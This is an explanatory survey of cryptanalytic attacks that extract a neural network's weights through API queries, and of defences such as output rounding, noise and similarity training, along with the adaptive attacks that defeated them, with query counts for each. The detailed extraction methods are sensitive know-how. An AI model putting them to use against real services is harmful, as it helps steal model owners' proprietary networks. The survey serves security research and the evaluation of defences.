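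It is less clear how far the attack extends to longer keys. AES derives a separate round key for each round from the main key. The first round key is the whole main key in AES-128, but only half of it in AES-256. Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, reports recovering the main key in linear time for all three key lengths. But Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, write that the known attacks recover only the first round key. Their own method recovers the second round key of AES-256 with about 2^39 queries, which would take about 17,000 years at 60 queries a minute.

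Gerault and colleagues also found a general way to protect such networks. As in Chen and colleagues' construction, extra layers push each input to 0 or 1, and force the output to zero if any input is too close to halfway between them. An attacker can work out the answer to any real-valued query from the answer to a query in bits, without knowing the key, so the protected network is exactly as secure as the cipher inside it. The method works for any cipher and enlarges the network only slightly, adding a fixed number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to the number of inputs and outputs.

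That proof assumes exact arithmetic with real numbers, but computers round their results. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. Kim and Lee found an input value that the protective layers fail to turn into a bit because of such rounding. They used it to recover the first round key of the protected AES-128 with 128 queries, which takes just over two minutes at 60 queries a minute. Greater precision doesn't help, because such a value exists in all four number formats they tested, from 16 to 64 bits.

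They also propose a repair that limits every input to the range from 0 to 1 before the protective layers process it. This blocks their attack and leaves the original proof intact. But nobody has proved that the repaired network is secure in finite precision, so other rounding errors might still expose the key. A provider could avoid the problem by converting inputs to bits in ordinary software before they reach the network. Chen and colleagues' theorem for real-valued queries also assumes exact arithmetic, so a program running one of their networks would need its own proof.

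### Networks that people train

Under these assumptions, no efficient method can extract every network with six or more hidden layers, but a particular network could still be easy to extract. Similarly, nobody knows an efficient method for ordinary computers to factor every large number, but it's easy to find a factor of an even one.

The theorems provide a distribution of networks on which every efficient attacker fails, which the extraction game requires. A designer samples from it by picking a random key and building the network for that key. But owners get their weights by training on data, and every attempt to train a network to compute AES has failed, which suggests that training rarely if ever produces such functions. An extraction method only needs to work on the networks that people sell, and those have learned patterns.

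An owner could try to combine the two by adding a pseudorandom term to a useful network. Suppose a spam filter returns a score from 0 to 1, and the owner adds either 0 or 0.001 to each score according to a pseudorandom function of the message. No efficient attacker can copy the scores to within 0.0004, because that would mean predicting the function. But a copy of the plain filter with 0.0005 added to every score is never off by more than 0.0005 and catches spam just as well, so the pseudorandom term makes the network provably hard to copy exactly but doesn't protect anything of value.

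Angluin and Kharitonov describe a way to lock a function so that it always answers "no" unless the input carries a valid digital signature. An attacker who can't forge signatures learns nothing from made-up inputs and has to rely on signed examples. They used the lock to show that, for some classes of functions, queries are no better than examples. A provider could build such a lock into a network, but customers would need signatures for the inputs they wanted to submit, and an attacker with an account could get them in the same way.

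## How many queries have attacks needed when the API returns exact numbers?

Evidence about query counts for the networks people train comes from attacks, most of which assume an API that returns every digit of the output. Since 2020, researchers have successfully attacked deeper networks than Carlini and colleagues did and dropped some of their assumptions, but the newer attacks often needed many more queries or recovered only part of the network.

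### Why a change of slope reveals weights

When a neuron in a ReLU network switches on, the slope of the output changes in proportion to that neuron's incoming weights. Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, and one of its neurons computes max(0, 2a + 3b − 6), which the output layer multiplies by 5. The neuron adds nothing to the output on the inactive side of its boundary, but on the active side it adds 10 to the slope in the direction of a and 15 in the direction of b. The other neurons don't switch there, so their contributions to the slope are the same on both sides and cancel when an attacker subtracts one slope from the other. The attacker gets 10 and 15, which shows that the neuron's two weights are in the ratio 2 to 3. The position of the boundary gives the bias on the same scale, so the attacker then needs only the neuron's sign.

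The change of slope doesn't reveal the sign, because the reversed neuron, max(0, −2a − 3b + 6), makes the same bend. Once attackers have the weights and signs of the first layer, they can treat the rest of the network as a smaller one and attack it the same way. Later layers are harder, though, because attackers can set their inputs only through the earlier layers, whose inactive neurons output zero.

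Exact digits matter because an attack estimates a slope by subtracting the outputs at two nearby inputs, and the difference is tiny compared with the outputs. Carlini and colleagues found that their first measurements had an error of about 10^-6 in the first layer. The error grew to about 10^-4 in the second layer, which can be enough to make the third impossible to recover. Their attack therefore has to refine each layer's weights before moving on to the next.

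### The 2020 baseline

Carlini and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input, and sees the raw output. They also assumed that the oracle calculates with 64-bit numbers, and that the network has a single output and uses only ReLU activations. Only the ReLU assumption seemed fundamental to them, and they left removing the others to future work.

The attack on the largest network, which had 100,480 weights, made 2^21.5 queries (about three million) in less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^-24.7, or about 0.00000004. Extracting a network with 80 inputs, two hidden layers and 4,020 weights took 2^18.5 queries (about 371,000), with a worst-case error of 2^-40.4. At 60 queries a minute, extracting the larger network would take 34 days and the smaller one a little over four.

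The attack needs a hundred times fewer queries than earlier work, as the paper's summary claims, but only on the deeper networks. On the network with 100,480 weights, the earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used 2^20.2 queries, fewer than half as many as the new one. But its copy was much less accurate, with an output error of up to 2^5.1, or about 34. On deeper networks, the new attack needed fewer queries than one that Rolnick and Körding published in the same year. With ten inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, their attack used 2^22 queries and the new one 2^16. When the hidden layers had 20 neurons each, their attack failed in all ten attempts, at 2^25 queries, while the new one succeeded with 2^17.1.

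### Wider and deeper networks

The 2020 attack tried every combination of signs in a layer, which made it impractical for most networks with wide layers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that avoid this search. The main one makes a small change to the input that affects one neuron much more than the others. The change usually reaches the output if the neuron is active, but is blocked if the neuron is inactive. The researchers tested their methods on an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. The earlier search would have had to try 2^256 combinations in each layer. The new methods found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a computer with 256 cores.

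This was not a complete extraction because, as Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep*, the test assumed the attacker already had the weights of every layer except for their signs. They also report that when Foerster and colleagues ran both steps on a range of networks in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, the main bottleneck was recovering the weights, not the signs. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, Foerster and colleagues' attack was given the first three layers perfectly but had found only six of the 16 neurons in the fourth when they stopped it after 36 hours.

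Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues found two reasons for this. A neuron deep in the network receives information about the input only through the active neurons before it, so the slopes around a single critical point may give too few independent equations to determine all the neuron's weights. The attack could also wrongly assign neurons from later layers to the layer it was recovering. After dealing with both problems, they recovered at least 93 per cent of the weights that mattered in each layer beyond the third, on a network of the same design. They still assumed all earlier layers were known perfectly.

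They then dropped that assumption and ran the attack from queries alone on three networks with eight hidden layers. It completed all the layers of the two narrowest networks, which had eight neurons per layer. The attack on the one trained on handwritten digits took about 297 million queries and less than two hours. It recovered 99.68 per cent of that network's effective weights, meaning those that can influence the output somewhere in the region of inputs under attack.

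That percentage overstates the quality of the copy, because about 93 per cent of this network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In the fifth to eighth layers, the attack found only 85 to 93 per cent of the effective weights. Of all inputs with values between −1,000 and 1,000, a quarter depend on at least one missing weight. On the rest, the copy's relative error was at most about 0.00003. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, so almost none of these inputs resemble a digit, and these figures don't measure how well the copy reads digits.

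More queries would not always fill the gaps, because sometimes an earlier neuron is inactive at every critical point of a later one. The attack then can't measure the weight between them, even though that weight affects the output at other inputs. In tests that attacked each layer separately, doubling the number of critical points raised the share of fully recovered inputs only from 74.1 to 74.8 per cent for the digit network, which has eight such weights. For the network with 16 neurons per layer, which has none, the share rose from 71.4 to 79.5 per cent. But the complete attack on this wider network failed at the seventh layer, where it found 12 of the 16 neurons and recovered those too imprecisely to continue.

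One wrong sign can also stop an attack, since it usually prevents the recovery of the next layer. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues retested the main 2023 sign method on the network with 1.2 million weights, with a limited budget, and it got 15 signs wrong. When they combined it with another of the 2023 methods, they got every sign right. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also improved the method. The improved version found every sign in their tests with 30 to 74 per cent fewer queries.

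### Which of the six assumptions still hold?

The assumption that Carlini and colleagues considered fundamental no longer holds in general. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) attack networks with smooth activation functions, including the sigmoid and GELU, a rounded relative of ReLU. These functions curve mainly within a narrow band and are nearly straight outside it, so an attacker can compare the straight parts on either side instead of looking for a sharp kink. For some of these functions, recovering the weights up to sign is even easier than for ReLU. The attacker can also work out which activation function the network uses.

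Zhang and colleagues object that this attack needs high numerical precision and may recover only some of the weights. They did better against privacy-preserving services, which use cryptography to run a network without exposing the customer's data. Such services often calculate with whole numbers that wrap around when they get too large. Each wrap-around makes the output jump, even if the activation function is smooth, and the jumps let Zhang and colleagues recover all the weights while needing much less numerical precision.

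Hiding the architecture offers little protection to the small networks that researchers have tested. Shen and colleagues guess the width of each layer and check the guess against the weights that the attack recovers. If the guess is too high, for example, the surplus neurons show up as zeros in the next layer's weights. Using whichever of their two methods needs fewer queries, they recovered the architecture and weights of a digit classifier with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons in 2^23 (8.4 million) queries. That method works only if no layer is wider than the one before it. Three tests of the other method were not complete attacks, because Shen and colleagues supplied the correct signs.

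Researchers have also extended extraction to convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Each position therefore acts as a neuron with most of its weights equal to zero, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their attack to work on such networks without modification. But many convolutional networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Max pooling adds bends wherever a different value becomes the largest, and attackers must distinguish these from the bends that neurons make.

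Two attacks published in 2026 handle max pooling when the architecture is known. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that the attacker doesn't need to know the architecture. The attacker can infer the size and spacing of the convolutions from the pattern of zeros in the recovered weights, and the pooling from the extra bends. Extracting a network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer took 2^20.48 queries (about 1.5 million) and less than three minutes. Finding the architecture used only 2^17.71 of those queries and added none to the total, because recovering the weights required them anyway. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Lei and colleagues, 2026) extracts convolutional networks from labels alone.

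The assumption of a single output was only for convenience. Additional outputs help the attacker because when one neuron switches, the slopes of all the outputs change together, in proportion to the same incoming weights. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses this to get several measurements from one query. For networks with 784 inputs and one hidden layer, its basic method measures a neuron's weights up to sign with 1,570 queries, compared with 6,268 for the 2020 method. Neither figure includes the search for a critical point, and Abad and colleagues don't attempt a complete extraction.

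The other three assumptions mostly still hold for these attacks. The attacker still needs unprocessed scores and very unusual inputs, although Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that probabilities would work as well as logits, because the bends remain visible after softmax. If a provider accepted only valid pixel values, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues' attack could not query most of its search region. But the attacker would also have less to recover, because a neuron that never switches on within the permitted range can be ignored, and one that is always on acts as part of a linear formula.

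High precision is the hardest of the three to do without. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues call rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic the main limit on their complete attack, and many deployed networks calculate with 32 or 16 bits. Abad and colleagues tested how lower precision affects the measurement of a single neuron in a trained network. They scaled each neuron's weight vector to length one, so with 784 inputs a typical weight is about 0.04. With 64-bit arithmetic, the largest error in any weight or bias was about 10^-10. With 32 bits, it was about 0.0008 for their basic method and 0.004 for the 2020 method. With 16 bits, it was about 0.2 for both, several times the size of a typical weight, and only about one attempt in a hundred gave a usable measurement.

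### How the number of queries grows

The table compares attacks that worked from queries alone. All of them needed exact scores and freely chosen inputs. The weight counts exclude biases, as in the 2020 paper.

| Attack | Network | Weights | Architecture known? | Queries | What the attacker recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 | 4,020 | Yes | 371,000 | All weights; output error at most 2^-40.4 |
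| Carlini and colleagues | 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 | 100,480 | Yes | 3.0 million | All weights; output error at most 2^-24.7 |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | 784 inputs, eight hidden layers of 8 | 6,728 | Yes | 297 million | 99.68% of effective weights; complete for 75% of inputs |
| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 8 | 25,104 | Yes | 933 million | 99.90% of effective weights; complete for 73% of inputs |
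| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues | 784 inputs, eight hidden layers of 16 | 14,352 | Yes | 592 million | Most of the first six hidden layers; failed at the seventh |
| Shen and colleagues | 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 | 54,912 | No | 8.4 million | Architecture and all weights; output error at most 2^-26.15 |
| Liu, Ma and colleagues | Two convolutional layers, one fully connected hidden layer | Not stated | No | 1.5 million | Architecture and all weights |

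The number of weights poorly predicts the number of queries an attack needs. The digit network with eight hidden layers has one-fifteenth as many weights as the largest 2020 network, but took a hundred times as many queries. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per weight on its largest network, while the attack on the deep digit network used about 44,000. At 60 queries a minute, copying the deep network would take more than nine years.

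The number of inputs affects the number of queries more predictably. When Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues attacked each layer separately, the network with 3,072 inputs took 4.2 times as many queries as the one with 784, which is close to the ratio of their inputs. Doubling the width of the hidden layers from 8 to 16 neurons multiplied the queries by 1.8. In the deep digit network, measuring the weights up to sign took 19 to 33 million queries per layer, with no sign of exponential growth from one layer to the next. But the researchers fixed the number of critical points to collect in each layer, so these figures partly reflect that choice. There are also too few measurements, and the networks are too small, to predict how many queries a network with millions of weights would need.

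### Why a successful attack gives only an upper bound

A successful attack proves only that a certain number of queries is enough for a particular network and kind of access, and another attack may need fewer. In 2020, the published query count for extracting one network fell from 2^22 to 2^16 within a year, a factor of 64. An owner who had used the first figure to set a limit of a million queries per customer would have been safe from the first attack but not the second.

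The same attack can use different numbers of queries in different tests. When Shen and colleagues reran the 2020 attack on three of its original networks, it used 1.3 to 3.2 times as many queries as the original paper reports. On two of these networks, their own method used slightly fewer queries than the rerun, although it also had to discover the architecture. Hiding the architecture cannot make extraction easier, so the rerun must have used more queries than necessary.

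Failed attacks don't give a lower bound either. In 2024, Foerster and colleagues' attack couldn't finish a network's fourth layer in 36 hours. A year later, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues took about 40 minutes on the fourth layer of a network of the same design, and recovered 99.6 per cent of its effective weights. A lower bound, like the one from the counting argument, has to hold for every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet.

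## Do rounding, noise or special training raise the number?

Most of the attacks described so far need every digit of the output, so an owner can defend against them by rounding it. An owner can also add random noise to the output, or train the network so that its neurons are harder to tell apart. Each of these defences has completely stopped an existing attack in tests, but each time researchers have then changed the attack and recovered much of what the defence had hidden.

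### Distance makes up for missing digits

An attack on a ReLU network estimates slopes by comparing the outputs at two inputs. In the small network described at the start, the output is 3x − 6 for inputs between 1 and 3, so the true outputs at 2 and 2.001 are 0 and 0.003. If the API rounds to two decimals, it returns 0 for both, and the estimated slope is 0 instead of 3. The same happens almost everywhere on the graph, so an attack that relies on tiny differences can't measure slopes or find where they change.

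The inputs 1.5 and 2.5 give outputs of −1.5 and 1.5, which yield the correct slope of 3. Rounding moves each output by at most half a step, here 0.005, so it changes the difference between two outputs by at most 0.01, however far apart the inputs are. The slope is that difference divided by the distance between the inputs, so the error in the slope shrinks as the distance grows. Over a distance of 1, the error is at most 0.01, a third of one per cent of the slope.

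But the inputs can't be too far apart, because the graph bends at 1 and 3. The outputs at 0 and 3 are −3 and 3, which gives a slope of 2, but no part of the graph has that slope. The inputs have to be far enough apart for the rounding error not to matter and close enough to avoid crossing the next neuron's activation boundary. Rounding defeats this approach only if the rounding step is so coarse that no distance meets both conditions. That threshold depends on the network, because closely spaced boundaries limit the distance and gentle slopes produce smaller differences in output.

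### A threshold in very small networks

Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja measured this trade-off in an MIT course project, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*. Their networks calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded only the final output. In their notation, rounding to N bits means using a step of 2^(1−N), which is about 5 × 10^-10 at 32 bits and 0.00003 at 16 bits. Rounding to two decimals corresponds to roughly 8 bits, and rounding to four decimals to roughly 14.

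Noman and colleagues first ran the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues on three network designs, each trained from three random starts. The attack succeeded in eight of nine cases when the outputs were unrounded and in none when they were rounded to 32 bits or more coarsely. Rounding to 32 bits changed the outputs by only about one part in 10^10 on average. That is about a million times larger than the noise of 64-bit arithmetic, although they describe it as below that noise. Hardly any customer would notice a change that small, so the defence seemed to have no drawback.

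Noman and colleagues then wrote an attack that measures over longer distances and tested it on two designs with a single hidden layer of 10 or 20 neurons, again with three random starts each. It succeeded in all six cases at 20 bits or finer, in five at 18 bits, in one at 16 bits and in none at coarser settings. They conclude that an owner has to round to 16 bits or fewer. That changes the outputs by about five parts in a million, which many services could still tolerate.

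The threshold depends on what counts as success. Noman and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the original's output. That is a very loose standard compared with the 2020 attack, whose copies of unrounded networks were wrong by less than a ten-millionth. The best copies at 32 bits had a relative error of about 0.0001, and at 20 bits the error was still below 0.1. Rounding therefore made the copies much worse well before the attack counted as a failure. Rounding to 20 bits may help an owner who wants to keep the exact weights secret, but an owner worried about even a crude copy can't be sure that rounding to 16 bits is enough.

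One larger test, on a network with 80 inputs and 40 hidden neurons, shows how the number of queries changed.

| Rounding | Queries | Time at 60 a minute | Copy's relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 7.7 million | 89 days | 0.12 |
| 20 bits | 9.0 million | 104 days | 0.11 |
| 18 bits | 12.2 million | 141 days | 0.35 |
| 16 bits | 31.5 million | 365 days | 0.68 |
| 8 bits | 47.8 million | 553 days | 0.74 |
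| 4 bits | 46.1 million | 534 days | No usable copy |

As precision fell from 32 to 18 bits, the number of queries rose by less than 60 per cent, while the copy's error nearly tripled. At 16 bits, the attack used four times as many queries as at 32 and still failed. Noman and colleagues explain that most measurements long enough to overcome the rounding ran into another neuron's boundary, so making more of them didn't help.

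Even at 32 bits, the finest rounding, the attack used more than 2,000 queries per weight on this network of about 3,300 weights, compared with about 30 for the 2020 attack on its largest network. The comparison is rough because the networks and programs differ, but it suggests that having to give up tiny differences may add more queries than each further bit of rounding does. A more efficient version of the new attack could reduce that increase.

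A preliminary test on a deeper network fits poorly with the claimed safe range. The network had ten inputs and two hidden layers of 15 neurons. The copy's relative error was 0.117 at 32 bits, 0.122 at 16 and 0.114 at 8, and the attack failed only at 4 bits. If 16 bits were a general threshold, the attack should also have failed at 8. The copy was slightly more accurate at 8 bits than at 32, so something other than rounding probably limited its accuracy. But the test used only one network, trained from one random start, so the result may not apply to others. Noman and colleagues trained all their networks briefly on random data, and the largest is the one in the table. They expect large commercial networks to have a similar threshold, but they couldn't test this.

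Rounding the weights, which many owners do to save memory, gives much less protection than rounding the outputs. In the MIT tests, the 2020 attack still worked nearly perfectly on networks whose weights had been rounded to 16 bits, and failed only at 8 bits. A network with rounded weights still has perfectly flat panels and sharp kinks, so an attacker who sees its exact outputs can recover the rounded weights.

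### Random noise

Repeating a query reveals nothing new when the API uses ordinary rounding, but it works against random noise, as it does against random wrong labels. If the API adds fresh noise with an average of zero to each answer, the attacker can take the mean of many answers. Averaging 100 answers typically reduces the noise to a tenth, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to a hundredth. Each additional correct digit therefore requires 100 times as many queries, which makes extraction harder but not impossible.

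Some kinds of random rounding reveal more than ordinary rounding does. Suppose the true output is 0.3 and the API returns whole numbers. Ordinary rounding always returns 0. An API that rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely, returns 1 three times in ten on average and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.3, so repeated queries reveal the digit that ordinary rounding hides. Noman and colleagues didn't test noise or random rounding, but they argue that with either one, an attack's success depends on how many queries it can make.

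### Rounding and noise inside a transformer

Attackers don't always need to repeat queries to overcome noise. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) tested both defences on part of a transformer, the type of network most language models use. Each transformer block contains a small feed-forward network with one hidden layer. Its activation function is often smooth, so there are no kinks to find. Hasan and Vassilev instead measure curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, which also depends on each neuron's incoming weights.

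The attack targeted small image classifiers whose feed-forward network had 64 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. It recovers the direction of each neuron's incoming weights, meaning the ratios between them, but not their overall size. A score of 1 means every direction is exactly right. With exact outputs, 8,193 queries gave an average score of about 0.92 for networks using the GELU activation function and 0.94 for those using SiLU, another smooth function.

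Rounding the outputs to four decimals cut the score for a GELU network to 0.33, about what random guesses would score if each were paired with the neuron it most resembled. Adding random noise with a typical size of 0.0001 had almost the same effect. Hasan and Vassilev then let the attack measure over longer distances, and the score rose to 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise. Distance helps even more here than it does with slopes, because doubling it cuts the effect of an output error on measured curvature to a quarter. But curvature varies from place to place, so measuring over too long a distance blurs it.

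The longer measurement takes no more queries than the short one, but an attacker who doesn't know which distance works best has to try several. Trying five would take about 41,000 queries, or just over 11 hours at 60 a minute. Rounding to four decimals therefore raised the number of queries in this test by perhaps a factor of five. This rounding is coarser than the 16-bit setting that stopped most of the MIT attacks, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable because the networks' outputs differ in size.

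An ordinary API customer couldn't carry out this attack, because the attacker must be able to choose the inputs to one internal block and read all 64 of its outputs. Customers normally reach a block only through the layers before it and see only the last layer's output. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that a service that runs different parts of a model on different machines might expose a block this way. They tested the defences on one trained model, and they say their results don't show that rounding or noise can never prevent extraction.

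### Networks that calculate with fewer digits

A network that calculates with 16-bit numbers rounds its results at every step, whether or not the owner intends this as a defence. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers (2026)* argues that extraction attacks of the kind Carlini and colleagues began typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic and therefore don't apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks it studies. The single-neuron measurements described earlier support this, since they almost always failed at 16 bits.

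But low precision doesn't stop every attack. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, extracted complete transformer blocks of up to about a million weights that ran natively in 64-, 32- or 16-bit arithmetic. They tested two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, which divide the bits differently between range and precision. The attack combines information from widely spaced inputs, because rounding would obscure the tiny differences that earlier methods use.

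At the largest size, the attack needed between 0.26 and 0.47 queries per weight, or fewer than 500,000 in total. The 2020 attack needed 30 queries per weight, but each of those returned only one number. Here each answer contained 256 numbers, so the attacker read at least 66 numbers per weight. The copy's relative error on new inputs was at most 2.2 × 10^-15 with 64 bits, 5.5 × 10^-7 with 32 bits, 0.001 with FP16 and 0.008 with BF16.

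The last figure is less reassuring for an owner than it looks. A BF16 number has only eight significant binary digits, so storing a result in this format can change it by up to 0.4 per cent. A copy with an error of 0.8 per cent is therefore nearly as exact as the original's arithmetic. Low precision limits how exactly anyone can recover the weights, but it also reduces the quality of the service by a similar amount.

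Zheng and colleagues, like Hasan and Vassilev, assume that the attacker can send numbers straight into a block and read its raw output. They also used synthetic blocks instead of parts of a working language model. Their result shows that 16-bit arithmetic alone is not a barrier, but they didn't attack the convolutional networks in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, which have a different design.

### Training neurons to be alike

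In *Train to Defend*, Kurian and Aysu (2025) change how the network is trained and leave its answers exact. They add a training penalty for differences between the weights of neurons in the same layer. The usual attack isolates a neuron by crossing its activation boundary and no other. Kurian and Aysu reasoned that if similar neurons switch at the same inputs, the attacker will measure only their combined effect and can't separate them. Because the attack works through the layers in order, they expected protecting the first layer to protect the whole network.

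The researchers tested the method on fully connected networks with up to 100,480 weights. An existing attack extracted the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours. It had extracted none of the networks retrained with the penalty when the researchers stopped it after 48 hours. Retraining changed the networks' accuracy at reading handwritten digits by less than one percentage point, and the defence adds no work when the network answers queries. In NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (2025), Aysu said the attack "essentially doesn't have a path forward", though he expected people to find a way around the defence eventually.

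Kurian and Aysu state that their defence "does not improve the theoretical security", because the number of queries an attack needs still grows only polynomially with the size of the network. They estimate the attacker's chance of success from the share of inputs at which only one neuron of a pair is active. In one network, the penalty reduced this share from 0.74 to 0.0017 for the least similar pair. But the estimate assumes random inputs, and attackers choose theirs. The formula also leaves out the biases, so it implies that an attacker could never separate two neurons with equal weights and different biases, even though they switch at different inputs.

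The idea has a deeper difficulty, which is easiest to see when two neurons are identical. Suppose both compute max(0, 2a + 3b − 6), and their outgoing weights are 5 and 4. When they switch on together, the slope changes by 18 in the direction of a and by 27 in the direction of b. The ratio of 2 to 3 is correct for both neurons. The attacker can replace them with one neuron whose outgoing weight is 9, and the copy will compute exactly the same function. If the neurons' weights differ, their boundaries do too, and a short enough measurement can usually cross one without the other.

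In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the defence had not made similar neurons switch together as intended. They examined about 1.6 million small steps around activation boundaries in six protected networks that Kurian and Aysu had released, repeating each step at five lengths. At the three shortest lengths, no step crossed more than one first-layer boundary. At the longest, 3.4 per cent did so in the worst-affected network.

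The old attack had failed for another reason. It measures the same neurons many times at different inputs, then sorts the measurements by neuron. Its sorting rule assigned two measurements to the same neuron if a small number of their 784 weights agreed, even if the others were quite different. Similar neurons matched this way so often that the program grouped the whole first layer together in the four networks where Wu and colleagues examined the sorting.

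Wu and colleagues replaced this rule with one that compares all the measured weights and the biases. Recovery of the first layer's weights rose from 0 to 100 per cent in all six networks, with a relative error of at most 2^-22.27, or about 0.0000002. They didn't change the protected networks or request a new kind of answer, so the outputs must already have contained enough information to recover those weights.

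Wu and colleagues recovered the first layer's weights only up to sign and did not continue to the later layers, so the extraction is incomplete. Kurian and Aysu had also hoped that similar neurons would make the signs harder to find, which Wu and colleagues did not test. But Kurian and Aysu argued that protecting only the first layer was enough because an attacker would be unable to get past it, and the new attack removes most of that obstacle.

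### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence, like a cipher, should be judged on the assumption that attackers will learn how it works. An API's customers can see how many decimals it returns, and anyone can read a published training method. Running an old attack against a new defence tests only an attacker who hasn't noticed the change. The 48-hour test of *Train to Defend* was less demanding than it looked, because a program with an unsuitable sorting rule could have run for far longer without recovering a single neuron.

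In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker has full knowledge of the defence and makes a serious attempt to defeat it. Wu and colleagues call this essential. Hasan and Vassilev add that evaluators should test different measurement distances and record how much the defence harms honest customers. But even when an adaptive attack fails, as the MIT one did on most networks at 16 bits, the failure doesn't establish a lower bound on the number of queries needed.

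None of these studies proves the formula an owner would want, one that gives the smallest sufficient number of queries for each rounding step, and no such theorem seems to exist for ordinary trained networks. Hasan and Vassilev prove that, under certain conditions, small errors in the measured curvature cause only small errors in the recovered directions, but that guarantee helps the attacker. The counting argument covers every possible attack, but halving the number of bits in each answer only doubles the minimum it gives. For the network in the table at 18 bits, that minimum is roughly 10,000 queries even if every weight consists of 64 random bits, while the attack used 12.2 million and produced a poor copy. The true minimum for a copy of that quality could be anywhere below 12.2 million.

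A proof would also have to account for the coarsest useful rounding, in which the API returns only a label. Wu and colleagues point out that researchers have extracted networks from labels alone, so reducing the precision of the answers can't by itself prevent extraction in general.

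## Does extraction need exact points on the decision boundary?

Attacks that use scores look for critical points, which need not lie on the decision boundary. When an API returns only labels, an attacker can detect a neuron switching only at an intersection point, where its activation boundary crosses the decision boundary. Label-only attacks therefore have to locate the decision boundary very precisely. They can do this without scores because the labels differ on either side of the boundary.

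### Locating a boundary with yes-or-no answers

The small network described at the start outputs "yes" when y is positive, which happens between x = 2 and x = 6. If an attacker knows only that the output is "no" at 1 and "yes" at 4, the label must change somewhere in between. The midpoint, 2.5, returns "yes", so the change lies between 1 and 2.5. Next, 1.75 returns "no" and 2.125 returns "yes", so the range narrows to 1.75 to 2.125. Each query halves the range and so adds one binary digit to the attacker's estimate. Ten queries shrink it from 3 to about 0.003, and 53 shrink it to roughly the gap between neighbouring 64-bit numbers near 2, where the search ends only because the attacker can't submit a closer input.

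At 60 queries a minute, the attacker locates the decision boundary to about 16 digits in under a minute, even though the answers contain no digits. That precision comes from the inputs, so hiding the outputs doesn't reduce it.

However, an attacker learns very little about the weights from the positions 2 and 6, because every network whose output is positive only between them gives the same labels. The decision boundary has a shape for an attacker to study only if the network has two or more inputs.

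### What a bend in the boundary reveals

One example network has inputs a and b and two neurons, max(0, a − 1) and max(0, b). Its output is the second neuron minus the first, minus 1, and the label is "yes" when the output is positive. For a below 1, the first neuron is inactive and the label changes at b = 1. For a above 1, it changes at b = a. On a graph with a on the horizontal axis, the decision boundary is horizontal up to the point (1, 1), where the first neuron switches on, and then slopes upwards. An attacker who follows the boundary closely enough to notice the turn has found an intersection point without seeing any scores.

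A bend in the decision boundary gives an attacker less information than a critical point found using scores. From labels, an attacker can learn how the boundary tilts on each side of the bend, but not how quickly the score changes across the boundary, so one bend usually isn't enough to determine the neuron's weights. With three inputs, for example, the decision boundary is a folded sheet and the fold is a straight line. That line lies in the neuron's activation boundary, which is a plane, but many planes contain the same line. A second fold made by the same neuron normally determines the plane. The attacker therefore has to collect many bends and work out which belong to the same neuron.

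Bends also give evidence about a neuron's sign. In the example, the boundary's position depends on *a* only where the first neuron is active. In a larger network, other neurons affect the boundary's tilt on both sides of a bend, so a single bend may be misleading and the attacker has to combine evidence from many.

### From four neurons to 832

In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) published the first attack that recovers a ReLU network's weights from labels alone. They note that the researchers behind several score-based attacks had regarded label-only access as a defence. Their attack makes the same assumptions as the 2020 attack, which used exact scores, except that the network gives only yes-or-no answers.

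Its computing time grows roughly as n · 2^(n² + n + k) for n neurons in k hidden layers. Four neurons in two layers take about 2^24 (17 million) steps. Sixteen neurons in one layer would take about 2^277, far more than it would take to try every AES-128 key. The query formula also contains a factor of 2^n, although later authors describe the number of queries as polynomial. Some of the networks in the experiments had about 100,000 weights, but none had more than four hidden neurons, so nearly all the weights connected a very large number of inputs to those few neurons.

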